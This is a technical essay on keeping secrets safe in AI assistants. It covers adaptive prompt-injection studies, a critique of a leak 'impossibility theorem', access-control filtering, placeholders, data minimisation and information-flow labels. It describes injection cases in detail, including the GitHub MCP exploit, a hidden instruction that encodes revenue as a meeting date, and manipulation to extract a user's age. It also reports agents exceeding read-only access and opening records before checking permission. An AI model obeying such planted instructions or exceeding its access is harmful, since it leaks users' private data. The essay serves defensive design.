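- The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as summarised by Digital Applied (2026), gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive injections in coding tasks, against 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario.
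- Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan. A later review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, noted a further improvement against indirect injection.

These numbers come from different attacks and may not measure the same thing. A 0.41% success rate per attempt would mean a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts, whereas a 0.41% rate per scenario would already account for repeated attempts.

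Attacks that worked on last year's models may also be a poor guide to attacks designed for this year's. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes attacks that AI agents adapted to the target model. Sixteen agents in eight teams wrote injections, tested them on the model and shared notes and scores, with at most 320 tests per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, the goal was to make the model call one particular tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one that logs someone's blood pressure when the user had asked to book a tutoring session. An attack counted as successful only if every argument of the call was correct or very nearly so.

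When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack, the most robust target was Gemini 4 Argon itself. It resisted in 87% of scenarios through the first 150 tests and in 66% through the full budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% and 10%, respectively. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted in 1% through the full budget, although they do well on ordinary capability tests. A company that switches to one of them to save money may lose most of its protection, even if its own code stays the same.

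The attacking model mattered as much as the target. When Kurakin and colleagues used weaker Gemini models as attackers, Argon resisted attack in practically every scenario through 150 tests. If attack skill keeps rising with general ability, developers will have to keep improving their models' resistance to keep the failure rate from rising.

The experiment was harsher than ordinary use because the researchers turned off Google's defences outside the model, and because they chose mostly harmless goals to test only whether the model followed the wrong source. A thief who wants the assistant to forward all of Alex's mail must also get past whatever the model has learned about suspicious requests. In a smaller experiment with the outside defences on, an attacker with 25 tests per scenario succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

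### TRAP's impossibility theorem

Moon and colleagues argue that no instruction or training can solve the problem they measured. A model computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. They reason that part of the secret therefore always has some chance of appearing, and that a long enough attack will bring it out.

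In the theorem, s is text containing the secret and N is the length of the attacker's text. There are two assumptions:

1. At each position t from 1 to N there is a possible event Eₜ that triggers a leak. Its probability, given s and the attacker's text so far, is greater than some fixed ε > 0.
2. If the model completes its task using s, then at least one of the events Eₜ occurs.

The chance of no trigger at any one position is at most 1 − ε, so the chance of none at all N positions is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. From this they conclude:

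P(leak) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ ≥ 1 − e^(−εN)

The right-hand side approaches 1 as N grows.

Assumption 2 is too strong. The proof treats a trigger as a leak, so the assumption means that a model that succeeds at its task also leaks. This is already stronger than the conclusion, and it makes ε and N unnecessary. The paper's justification is that a model must process a secret to use it, so the secret affects the output probabilities. This shows only that a leak is possible.

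Assumption 1 alone would not be enough for the proof, because softmax guarantees a positive probability at each step but not a fixed minimum across all steps. If the chance of a leak is 0.1% at the first step and halves at every step after that, the total chance never exceeds 0.2%, however long the attack. A model whose raw scores stay within a fixed range does have a minimum token probability, but with scores up to 40 apart and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it is only about 4 × 10⁻²³. An attacker relying on that minimum would need more than 10²² steps for an even chance of a leak.

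The steps of the proof are also a problem. N is the number of tokens in the attacker's text, but softmax applies to tokens in the model's output. A model that answers with one token samples only once, however long the attack is. The proof also multiplies the probabilities for separate positions, which assumes that the absence of a trigger at one position never makes a trigger at the next less likely.

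Many programs keep only the most likely tokens and set the probability of the others to exactly zero, instead of sampling from the full softmax distribution. Greedy decoding keeps only the most likely token. Moon and colleagues used greedy decoding wherever a model allowed it, so the softmax argument does not apply to most of the leaks that the theorem is meant to explain. Cutting off unlikely tokens still doesn't protect the secret, because greedy decoding always reveals a secret that is the most likely continuation.

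The most serious difficulty is that softmax also gives positive probability to secrets the model has never seen. A model that never received the bank customer's PIN still has a 63% chance of stating it at least once in 10,000 random guesses, and by the theorem's reasoning, this would count as a leak. The paper lists blocking the secret's tokens as a way to bring the leak probability to zero, but blocking can itself reveal the secret, as deleting the PIN from every reply did.

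Nobody should treat an instruction or ordinary training as a guarantee. This practical advice from the theorem is still sound, but it already follows from the definition of a hard guarantee. Moon and colleagues replace private values with placeholders before the model receives them, and this remedy does not depend on the proof.

### A thousand tries

The theorem's formula is correct for independent tries that each have the same chance of success. If that chance is p, the probability of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 1,000:

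1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a model fails independently on 0.1% of injection attempts, an attacker who tries 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Reducing the failure rate to 0.01% lowers the risk over 1,000 tries from about 63% to about 9.5%, so better models help, but over 10,000 tries the risk is again about 63%. If GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% failure rate applied independently to every indirect injection, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 24 attempts.

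A model can leak a secret even when no one is trying to extract it. An assistant that writes 1,000 replies a day with a secret in its context has 1,000 chances a day to leak it.

Real attempts, however, are correlated. Suppose that one injection in 1,000 always works on a certain assistant and the other 999 never do. An attacker who picks one at random and sends it 1,000 times still has only a 0.1% chance of success. This protects Alex somewhat, but it protects the provider less, because an attacker who finds the working injection can use it against everyone with the same assistant. In the contest that Zou describes, 15–50% of attacks also worked on other models.

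Attempts can also become more successful with practice. In the agent-swarm experiment, 87 of 100 scenarios survived 150 tests, and 66 survived all 320. If each test had the same chance of success, about 74 should have survived all 320, or more if some scenarios were harder than others. The difference is only eight scenarios, so luck may explain part of it, but we would expect such a difference from agents that read each other's notes.

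A provider can limit the number of tries by capping requests from one account. A stranger who emails Alex may also never learn what the assistant did with his message, whereas the agents in that experiment saw the result of every attempt. But the stranger can open his own account with the same assistant and practise there. If the assistant uses an open-weight model, he can practise on his own computer, where no provider can limit him.

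Failed attempts may also give an attacker away. A thousand strange emails to one mailbox should attract attention, and a provider can close an account that keeps probing. Successful attacks are harder to notice. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* explains that its research measured both whether attacks worked and whether they went undetected, and warns that users can't protect themselves from attacks they can't see. Accidental leaks are even harder to notice because no suspicious messages come before them.

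Given these replies, 63% is a poor prediction for any particular system. The true risk may be far lower for a single mailbox that an attacker can reach only a few times, but 1,000 tries is a small number for a popular assistant with millions of users.

### What these protections do well

The best argument for best-effort protections is that they can cover rules about meaning. Alex may want the assistant to summarise a dispute fairly, or to avoid hinting to Marco that the quarter went well. Nobody can write ordinary code that recognises every hint, but a developer can state the rule in one sentence, and a good model will usually follow it. Developers can also train a model to refuse a request because of its consequences, even if the sender and recipient are both permitted.

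These protections also seem to reduce usefulness only slightly when the model does not have to pass the secret to a tool, since 219 of 220 tasks were completed. The assistant can still tell Marco when the sales meeting is, which it could not do if Priya's email were withheld.

These protections still stop many real attacks. Most senders of malicious email do not have access to Gemini 4 Argon and 320 scored attempts. Although Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested, they still recommend detectors as a useful but limited part of a defence, because detectors block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install.

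Developers therefore tend to combine these protections. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes a layered strategy for Gemini that includes adversarial training and other hardening of the model. If a classifier misses 10% of attacks and the model obeys 1%, only 0.1% get past both, provided that the attacks the classifier misses are no more effective against the model than the ones it catches. That condition may not hold against an adaptive attacker, who searches for texts that defeat both layers.

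## Withholding data from the model

Instructions, training and classifiers all deal with text that has reached the model or is about to. If a company never sends a secret to the model, it needs none of them to protect that secret, and the two-line proof given for Priya's email holds for every model. The hard part is deciding what to leave out. A company can't do this by hand for every model call, so ordinary code has to do it, using information the company already has.

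### Searching only what the asker may read

Most companies record who may read each file in an access control list of people and groups. Suppose Marco asks the company assistant how the quarter went. A search that respects these lists runs as follows:

1. The application takes Marco's identity from his login session and looks up his groups, say "all staff" and "marketing".
2. The orchestrator sends the search engine his question with a filter that admits only documents whose list includes Marco or one of his groups.
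3. The engine ranks the documents that pass the filter and returns the best matches.
4. The orchestrator puts those passages in the context and runs the model.

Only the finance group may read the sales report, so the filter excludes it when anyone else asks a question. The model then answers from the staff newsletter or replies that it found nothing. An adversary in the model's place would also receive only the documents that pass the filter.

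The user's identity must come from the login session. If the model filled in the user's name as an argument of the search tool, the adversary would write "Priya". *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes a related problem with agents that query databases. How well a company can protect such an agent may depend on the database it already uses. PostgreSQL and SQL Server have built-in features that restrict each user to certain rows. MySQL does not, and the usual workaround keeps the user's permissions in a variable that MySQL cannot make read-only.

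The alternative is to retrieve everything and tell the model what the user is allowed to know. This soon fails, because a search engine ranks documents by relevance and the confidential sales report is the most relevant to Marco's question. In *Securing the Agent* (2026), searches without an access check leaked other customers' data in 98–100% of probes.

Alpay and Alpay (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *AgentSecBench*. They gave two small open-weight models a permitted record and another customer's record, which contained a secret marker and an instruction to disclose it. With no defence, the models output the marker in 3 of 16 runs. When the program put delimiters around the records and stated that the text inside was only data, they output it in 9 of 16, though with so few runs the increase could be due to chance. When code removed the other customer's secret first, they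 output it in none of the 16 runs. That count would be weak evidence by itself, but the marker was not in the context, so a model could have produced it only by inventing it.

Larger models follow access rules better, but unevenly. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) had models write database queries for users who could see only some rows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules in 2.8% of cases and DeepSeek-Coder in 50%. A model used as the filter also makes mistakes. The filter described in *ARBITER* (2025) made the right access decision 85% of the time.

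### Where to put the filter

Code can also filter after the search, by fetching the best matches from the whole collection and dropping the forbidden ones before the model runs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the easiest method to build and the weakest, since a single filter failure gives the model a forbidden document that the search has already retrieved. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of protections for document search, cites a measurement in which this method exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries.

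That figure doesn't show that the model received the text. Even a late filter keeps forbidden text from the model if it always runs. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested filters on the stored memories of an assistant. Forbidden items appeared in 82% of 100,000 contexts without a filter and in none with one, whether the code filtered before or after ranking. Filtering also helped the assistant find more of what its users were allowed to see, because forbidden items no longer took up places among the top results.

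However, filtering after the search can leave the model with too few results. If the search returns the 50 best matches and all of them are forbidden, the model gets nothing, even if the 51st would have answered the question.

Neither position prevents leaks through the order of search results. Search engines commonly give more weight to rare words, and many measure rarity across the whole collection. Suppose Marco searches for "Falcon budget" and may read one page that mentions Falcon and another that mentions a budget. The page with the rarer word comes first. If the company has a hundred hidden documents about a Project Falcon, "Falcon" is no longer rare and the budget page moves to the top. The order of the results depends on documents Marco may not read, so the first line of the proof fails. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) reports that earlier researchers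 used such statistics to test whether chosen words appeared in hidden documents. It also demonstrates ways to amplify the leak in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two widely used search engines. A separate index for each group of readers removes the shared statistics, but the company has to store many documents several times.

Databases of people or customers can also leak data through lists of matching names. If a clerk asks about "Smith" and the system offers several Smiths to choose from, the list alone may reveal who is a patient or a client. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore recommends checking permissions before the system displays any matches, as well as before it runs the query.

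None of these checks protects integrity. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a document everyone may read can still contain an attacker's instructions.

### When several people see the answer

The search above checks one person's permissions, which is enough only if no one else sees the output. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) retells an example from the OpenID Foundation in which a chief financial officer connects an agent to a chat channel. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget. The agent searches with the officer's permissions, finds the executive salary schedule and posts its answer to the whole channel.

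Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose a rule for such cases. If P is the set of people involved and A(d) is the access list of document d, the system may put d in the context only if

P ⊆ A(d)

so every participant must be on the list. For a reply to an email, the participants are the user and all the recipients, including anyone copied in. For a jointly written document, they are everyone who can read it.

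Bhatt and colleagues' main example shows why human review can't replace withholding the data. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction for her assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it searches her mailbox, finds revenue of $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees an ordinary date and approves the email. An access check on Alice alone would allow all this, because she is allowed to read the revenue figure. Under their rule, the figure never enters the context, because Bob isn't allowed to read it. The system doesn't have to work out whether Bob's message is malicious, which would be difficult because Alice's manager might honestly ask for the same number.

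The rule makes an assistant less useful. An email's permitted readers are normally its sender and recipients, so a reply to an outsider can use little more than earlier correspondence with that person and public documents. Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception if Alice explicitly consents. She has to consent to the use of the source document, because looking at the draft told her nothing. Once she does, the guarantee no longer covers anything in that document.

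The set P must also include people who see the output later, such as someone who joins a channel next month and can scroll back to today's answer. If Marco joins halfway through a conversation, earlier answers based on finance documents may still be in the model's context, and the program must remove them before the model replies to him.

Kolhe, who works for Okta, a company that sells access-control products, links the missing audience check to four serious vulnerabilities found in 2025 in software from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce. The rule would have helped less than this link suggests, because in three of the cases the data went to an attacker's server, and in the fourth the attacker impersonated a legitimate user. None of these attackers would have been on a list of channel members. The guarantee holds only if the output can't reach anyone outside P, which requires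 separate restrictions on links, images and other ways for data to leave.

Many group assistants instead give the model private data and let it decide what to reveal. In *MuPPET* (2026), a privacy benchmark, the assistant takes part in a group chat while its prompt contains its owner's private memories. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had models control access to information, such as a salary database, that only some users were allowed to see. Across the 26 models tested, privacy violations increased as conversations went on. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) found that access to several users' profiles helped models work out whom a conversation was about, but also led them to use more information that nobody had revealed in the conversation.

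### Models trained on private documents

Access checks work on documents that stay outside the model until someone asks a question. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a company's documents, puts their content into the model, so keeping the documents out of the context no longer protects them.

Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to fine-tuning. If a company fine-tunes a public model on a set of documents, it may give the resulting model only to users who may read every document in the set. A weaker rule would require tracing each answer to the documents that influenced it, and output filters can't do this. Training with differential privacy limits the influence of single records, but Bhatt and colleagues consider it impractical for large groups of related records.

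If the company knows who should use the model, it can go through its files and keep those that all these people may read. Otherwise it has to choose the users and the documents together. Suppose it has 1,000 documents:

| Documents | Departments that may read them |
|---|---|
| 400 handbook pages | Sales, finance, legal, HR |
| 300 contracts | Sales, finance, legal |
| 200 price lists | Sales, finance |
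| 100 personnel files | HR |

A model for all four departments can use only the handbook, which has 400 documents. If the model doesn't serve HR, it can also use the contracts, for a total of 700 documents. If it doesn't serve legal either, it can add the price lists, for a total of 900. Bhatt and colleagues score each option by multiplying the number of departments by the number of documents. The scores are 1,600, 2,100 and 1,800, so the company would build the model for sales, finance and legal.

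In graph theory, such a pairing, in which every user may read every document, is called a biclique. Finding the one with the highest score is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each distinct access list, their program collects every document that all the groups on the list may read, adds any other group that may read them all, and keeps the highest-scoring result. The shortcut can miss the best choice. If three documents have the lists {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, E}, it finds only options that score 3, although A and B could share a model trained on all three documents, for a score of 6. Missing the best choice makes the model less useful but doesn't weaken security. An early version of the program is part of Microsoft's Copilot Tuning.

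Changes in access are harder to handle. If an employee loses the right to read one contract, a search engine needs only an updated access list, but a model fine-tuned on the contract has to be off limits to that employee until the company retrains it without the contract. Bhatt and colleagues leave changing and incorrect access lists to future work. If a conversation includes an outsider such as Bob, there may be no fine-tuned model that everyone is allowed to use, and the system then has to use a public one.

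### Placeholders

An agent that books a flight for Alex has to send the airline a passport number, but the model doesn't need to know the number. Moon and colleagues, whose TRAP benchmark found that models readily reveal such values, tested a way to keep them out of the context:

1. Code replaces the number in the document with a placeholder such as [passport_number] and stores the real value in a table that the model cannot access.
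2. The model requests the booking, with the placeholder as one of the arguments.
3. Code looks up the real value and inserts it when the booking function runs.

The model's context is the same whatever the passport number is, so the proof applies. If someone asks for the number, the model can output only the placeholder or a guess.

Two other conditions matter in practice, but TRAP tests neither because it looks for leaks only in the model's answers to direct questions. First, if the airline's confirmation repeats the passport number, code must swap it for the placeholder again before the confirmation enters the context. Second, code must limit where it inserts each value. An adversary in the model's place could write an email to himself with [passport_number] in the body, and a program that fills in every placeholder would send him the real number. To prevent this, the passport placeholder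 should work only in the booking function.

Most TRAP documents include images, such as scanned passports, so the program has to find each private value on the page and cover it. Moon and colleagues tried three set-ups:

| Set-up | How the program knows which values are private | How it finds them in an image |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (perfect information) | The researchers' labels | The source files used to draw the image |
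| Practical | The researchers' labels | Text-recognition software |
| Auto | A language model decides | Text-recognition software |

In the Oracle set-up, every model tested kept the requested value out of its answer at least 90% of the time, and task accuracy hardly changed. Both scores were lower in the other two set-ups, where misplaced masks left parts of values visible or covered text that the task required. Auto is only a best-effort protection because it relies on a model to recognise what is private.

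It may seem odd that perfect labels did not give a perfect score. Moon and colleagues offer three reasons:

- A value can appear in several places on a page or extend beyond the area marked for masking, which leaves fragments visible.
- The placeholder can be illegible if the masked area is too narrow. This would explain failed tasks better than leaks, since the value is still covered.
- Other fields can give a value away. Their example is a date of birth that a model reconstructs from an age and a birth month, although these would still leave about 30 possible days.

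Chance may also account for some of the leaks. TRAP's private fields include blood type, which has only eight common values, and its scoring program counts a leak whenever the right value appears in the answer. A lucky guess would therefore count as a leak, just as it would for the bank customer's PIN.

Placeholders also prevent the model from reasoning about the values they replace. If Alex's destination requires a passport valid for another six months, the model can't check the expiry date from a placeholder. Code can compare the dates and pass the model a yes or no, but this reveals whether the passport meets the requirement.

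### Releasing only what the task needs

Whether a fact should stay private often depends on the conversation. A doctor's office needs to know which medicines Alex takes, but a restaurant doesn't. Writing a rule for every combination of fact and task is impractical, so *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to select which facts to share for each task.

"AirGapAgent" considers outsiders who change the apparent context to obtain private data. In one example, an agent is booking a restaurant table when the other side says that aliens will attack Earth unless the agent reveals the user's age. An agent with the user's full profile in its context sometimes revealed it.

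AirGapAgent uses two model calls. The first, the minimiser, receives the user's task t and full profile U, and returns a subset:

U_min = Minimiser(t, U)

The second model talks to the outsider and receives only U_min. The outsider's question q is not an input to the minimiser, so U_min has the same distribution whatever q is, and the outsider cannot use q to get more data released. This satisfies the earlier definition of integrity, with the choice of data as the protected decision, and it holds for any minimiser that does not take q as input.

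The experiment used made-up user profiles and tasks such as booking a table or preparing for a job interview. With Gemini Ultra, a leading model at the time, the agents protected these shares of the private information:

| Agent | Plain question | Manipulative question |
|---|---|---|
| One model with the full profile | 94% | 45% |
| AirGapAgent | 97% | 97% |

AirGapAgent was less helpful, and correctly answered 89% of appropriate plain questions, compared with 99% for the single model.

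Confidentiality is still best-effort, because an adversary in the minimiser's place could release the whole profile. Even without an adversary, the minimiser makes mistakes. In a harder version of the test, with 26 profile fields and eight tasks, it withheld about 90% of what it should have. It never wrongly released a social security number, but it released the user's age in half the cases where the task didn't call for it. The second model refused to reveal some of the wrongly released fields, which brought protection to 97% when the question was plain and 93% when it was manipulative. Protection could not have fallen much below 90%, because the second model cannot reveal fields it does not have.

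The minimiser also depends on being given a precise task. When it was given only a general area, such as recommendations, it withheld 57% of private fields, down from 90% with the specific task. The answers counted as correct came from Gemini Ultra itself and are open to disagreement. For example, it labelled holiday preferences as appropriate to share in a job interview, on the grounds that an employer has to schedule shifts.

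The design's hard guarantee can also fail if the outsider writes the task. If Alex tells the agent to do whatever the sender of an email asks, the sender's words become the task t. Bagdasarian and colleagues also let the second model ask the user to release more data when a conversation seems to require it. The outsider can then try to persuade the user to agree, as in ordinary phishing.

Recent models can follow access rules well but don't always notice when one applies. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), agents had to check whether they were allowed to read certain business records before opening them. They sometimes opened the records first, but when given a checklist of what to verify, every model succeeded on at least 97% of these tasks. A 2026 minimiser would probably choose better than Gemini Ultra did, especially with a similar checklist, but its choice would still be best-effort.

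### Unmarked secrets and inferred facts

Code can withhold only data that a person or program has identified as sensitive. If Priya pastes her figures into a page that all staff may read, the access check will let Marco's assistant use them. Liu and colleagues found that some defences remained vulnerable when 5–10% of documents had randomly corrupted labels. They also cite a confidentiality filter that caught only 74% of what it should have when users didn't name the project they were asking about. Removing more text can make searches less useful without preventing every leak. One method of anonymising names and other details made searches miss up to 35% of relevant material and still left some leaks.

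The data a model is given can also reveal the data withheld from it. Bagdasarian and colleagues note that an email address in the form firstname.lastname can give away a person's name and suggest their gender or ethnicity. If the name is the secret, the proof never applied to a model that saw the address, because the address is derived from the name. The designer should have withheld both. The hiring-freeze memo that let Marco guess that sales were poor is a harder case. Withholding everything related to the sales figures would leave him with very little, so in practice companies accept some inference from permitted documents.

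Some tasks, such as summarising Alex's inbox, can't be done unless the model sees the secret itself. An access check removes nothing from the inbox, because Alex is allowed to read all of it. Placeholders could hide the sales figures, but Alex wants to know what the figures mean. A minimiser would rightly release both Priya's email and Marco's. For such tasks, any hard guarantee has to come from controlling where the model's output can go.

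## Labels that follow data through the model

Alex's assistant has to read the inbox to determine who needs a reply, which puts both Priya's figures and Marco's question in its context. The surrounding program can still control what happens next if it keeps track of what the model has read. It does this by attaching labels to data that record who may read it or who may have influenced it. In Microsoft's description of this technique, called information-flow control, the program labels every item that enters the context, passes the labels on to whatever the model produces, and checks them before each tool call.

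### Combining labels

A full label has two parts: R, the set of people who may read an item, and W, the set of people who may have influenced it. When two items go into one result, the result gets the label

(R₁, W₁) ⊔ (R₂, W₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, W₁ ∪ W₂)

When data from several sources is combined, a person should see the result only if they may read every source, so the result's label keeps only the readers that all the sources permit. The label also lists everyone who may have influenced any of the sources, because they may have influenced the result too.

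Labels are also ordered by how restrictive they are. The label (R₂, W₂) is at least as restrictive as (R₁, W₁) if R₂ ⊆ R₁ and W₁ ⊆ W₂, meaning that it adds no readers and keeps every influencer. Combining two labels gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. When an item is added to a context, the context's label therefore stays the same or becomes more restrictive.

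Many systems allow only two values for each part of a label, public or private for one part and trusted or untrusted for the other. A single untrusted item then makes the whole mixture untrusted, and a single private item makes it private.

Priya's email has the readers {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. Once the assistant has read both, the permitted readers of its context are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

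Alex's request adds no restriction because Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted and public by default. If Alex types a secret into the request, that default is wrong and the program needs to give the request a stricter label.

### Why the output inherits everything

In ordinary code, a program can trace a total to two particular spreadsheet cells. Nobody has an equivalent rule for tracing a language model's output to particular inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and concludes that, for now, a model's output has to carry the labels of all its inputs.

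The definition of a hard guarantee leads to the same conclusion. The guarantee has to hold for every possible model, and for any item in the context, some possible model would reveal it in the output. Even a seemingly harmless reply about lunch could reveal something about the sales figures, because an adversary in the model's place could suggest noon after a good quarter and one o'clock after a bad one.

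The program therefore keeps one label for the whole context, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to every tool call the model requests. When the assistant tries to answer Marco, the message has the label {Alex}, and the check blocks it. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, and the check would allow the message.

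The order in which the assistant reads and replies also matters. If it had answered Marco before opening Priya's email, its context would still have had the label {Alex, Marco}. After reading both emails, it can't write to Priya either, because Marco's email was not addressed to her.

Bhatt and colleagues apply the same test before the model runs, since all the participants may read every document exactly when they are all in the intersection of the access lists. But their system needs the list of participants before it assembles the context. With labels, the model can read the documents first and choose a recipient later, but the program may then reject the finished message.

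### The trust rule and the reader rule

With labels, a program can check the two rules from Costa and colleagues introduced earlier:

- **The trust rule:** a consequential action needs a trusted context and trusted arguments.
- **The reader rule:** data may go only to its permitted readers.

A developer has to decide which calls are consequential and which ones send data. The second decision is harder than it looks, because even a request to read a web page can contain a secret in its address. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelled version of the shell, the program through which coding agents run typed commands, and counts every network request as sending data for this reason. It cites a case in which OpenAI agents with read-only access to the web posted on a public wiki.

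The attack on a coding assistant mentioned earlier, first reported in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), shows what each rule does. Invariant Labs' researchers set up an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with one public repository and several private ones. They planted an issue with hidden instructions in the public repository and asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent followed the instructions, read the private repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public one. The pull request listed the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

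By default, the application asks users to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow". GitHub couldn't fix the problem alone, because its server had correctly carried out requests from an agent with the user's permissions.

Suppose the program labels everything from public repositories as public and untrusted, and everything from private ones as private and trusted. Whether the agent may then post in the public repository depends on what it has read:

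| The agent has read | Trust rule | Reader rule | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the public issue | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Only private code | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| The public issue and private code | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Every version stops the attack, but they differ in what else they permit. With the reader rule alone, the agent would still obey the stranger's issue. It could not publish the salary, but it could delete files in a private repository, because deleting them sends nothing to outsiders. The trust rule would prevent the deletion, but it alone would let the agent publish private code if the model misunderstood its task with no stranger involved. Requiring both rules prevents both the deletion and the leak, but the agent then can't even reply to a public issue on its own.

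Invariant Labs suggests a cruder rule that needs no labels and limits an agent to one repository per session. This also stops the attack, but it prevents the agent from copying a fix between two public projects.

### When either rule is enough

Microsoft's example policy for posting in a Teams chat channel allows a message if the context is trusted or every member of the channel may read the content. Otherwise, the system asks the user. Kim and colleagues use a similar rule for network requests. Security researchers call this robust declassification. Declassification is a deliberate decision to release confidential data to more readers, and "robust" means an attacker can't trigger it.

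Costa and colleagues reason that we can assume any release of data from a trusted context is intentional. That assumption depends on how the model behaves. An adversary in the model's place could read only trusted documents and still send them to anyone. If a company labels all internal email as trusted, the either-rule would let Alex's assistant send Priya's figures to Marco by mistake.

The either-rule gives a hard guarantee that untrusted text can't cause a leak, but only best-effort protection against leaks the model causes by itself. Kim and colleagues point out that a developer can remove the exception for trusted contexts, which would catch such mistakes but also block more legitimate work.

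### How labels pile up

After Alex's assistant has read private emails from two colleagues, it can write only to Alex. If it then reads even one newsletter from a stranger, its context becomes untrusted, and the trust rule bars it from taking any consequential action. Researchers call this buildup of restrictions label creep or taint explosion.

Kim and colleagues measured the effect on 17 office tasks, each run three times with GPT-6.2 Sol. They used the either-rule and had nobody to approve blocked actions. The agent completed all 24 runs in which the required data was entirely trusted or entirely public, but only 6 of the 27 that mixed untrusted and private data. With an ideal person approving every legitimate action, it completed 21 of those 27. In one failed run, the meeting date came from an email that the invitees were not allowed to read, so the agent asked the user to confirm the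 date instead of sending the invitation. This is less overcautious than it looks, because Bob's hidden instruction in the earlier example used a meeting date to extract a revenue figure.

Starting a new conversation clears the context, but saved data has to keep its labels. FLOWSH stores a label for each file, so if an agent downloads a script from an unknown site and opens it a week later, the new context becomes untrusted. The system in *SPA* (2026) also keeps labels between requests, and it gives each step the label of whatever determined whether the step runs. If an agent emails Marco only when sales have risen, the email inherits the label of the sales figures, even if it contains only a greeting.

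FLOWSH labels are also coarser than they need to be. Everything a command writes gets the combined label of all its inputs, including files it opens but doesn't read. Tracking the data inside each program would be more precise, but it would require separate tools for each programming language.

One remedy is to hide restricted data from the model that chooses the tool calls. Another is to work out which inputs the output depended on and drop the labels of the others.

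### Dropping labels that did not matter

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose a method with four steps:

1. The model writes an answer from all the documents in its context.
2. For each less restrictive label, the program keeps only the documents which that label covers, and computes how likely the model would have been to write the same answer from those alone.
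3. If the answer is nearly as likely as before, the program chooses that label and discards the other documents.
4. The model writes a new answer from the remaining documents, and the program returns only this answer, with the less restrictive label.

If Marco asks about lunch, the model could have written its reply without Priya's email. The program removes her email and has the model write the reply again, and the new version can go to Marco.

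In tests, the method found a better label in at least 17 of 20 agent conversations where one was possible, and for about 57% of 647 questions about news articles. These tests used Llama 2, an old model, but step 4 matters more than the accuracy of the estimate. If step 3 discards a document that the answer needed, the new answer may be worse, but it can't contain anything from that document.

Siddiqui and colleagues say that the approach can satisfy a "hard safety guarantee". With any model, this holds for the text of each answer, because the model that writes it receives only the remaining documents. But the choice of label in step 3 still depends on all the documents. An adversary in the model's place could write a lunch reply after a good quarter and quote Priya's figures after a bad one. The program would find Priya's email unnecessary only after the good quarter, so Marco would get a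 reply only in that case. He would learn one bit about the figures, which the earlier definition of confidentiality does not allow.

This leak disappears if the program has Marco set as the recipient from the start. The program can then skip steps 1 to 3 and always leave out what he may not read, as in the filtering described in the previous section.

An attacker can also make the method less useful by adding distracting text that changes the first answer, because the program may then be unable to drop the untrusted label. But the attacker still can't get their own words into an answer labelled as trusted.

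*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) estimates a passage's influence by measuring how much small changes to its numerical representation would change the model's output. In the paper's example, a job applicant hides in his CV an instruction to recommend him at a salary of $200,000. The measured influence on the recommendation is 82 bits for the hidden instruction and 27 bits for the employer's hiring criteria.

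A proof checked in Lean shows that, under certain regularity assumptions, the measure bounds the true influence of small changes. However, replacing a good quarter with a bad one is not a small change, and the measurement applies to only one model. If a program dropped a label because the measured influence was low, without rerunning the model with the passage removed, the protection would be best-effort. Štorek and colleagues mainly use the measure to select passages for a second model to judge, and in their tests it misses very few harmful ones.

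### Microsoft's prototypes

In 2026 Microsoft added labels to several of its products, though only as experiments so far. These products communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Each tool call and result can carry labels in a metadata field, for the whole message or for parts of it. Software that doesn't recognise the labels ignores them, so existing programs still work but get no protection.

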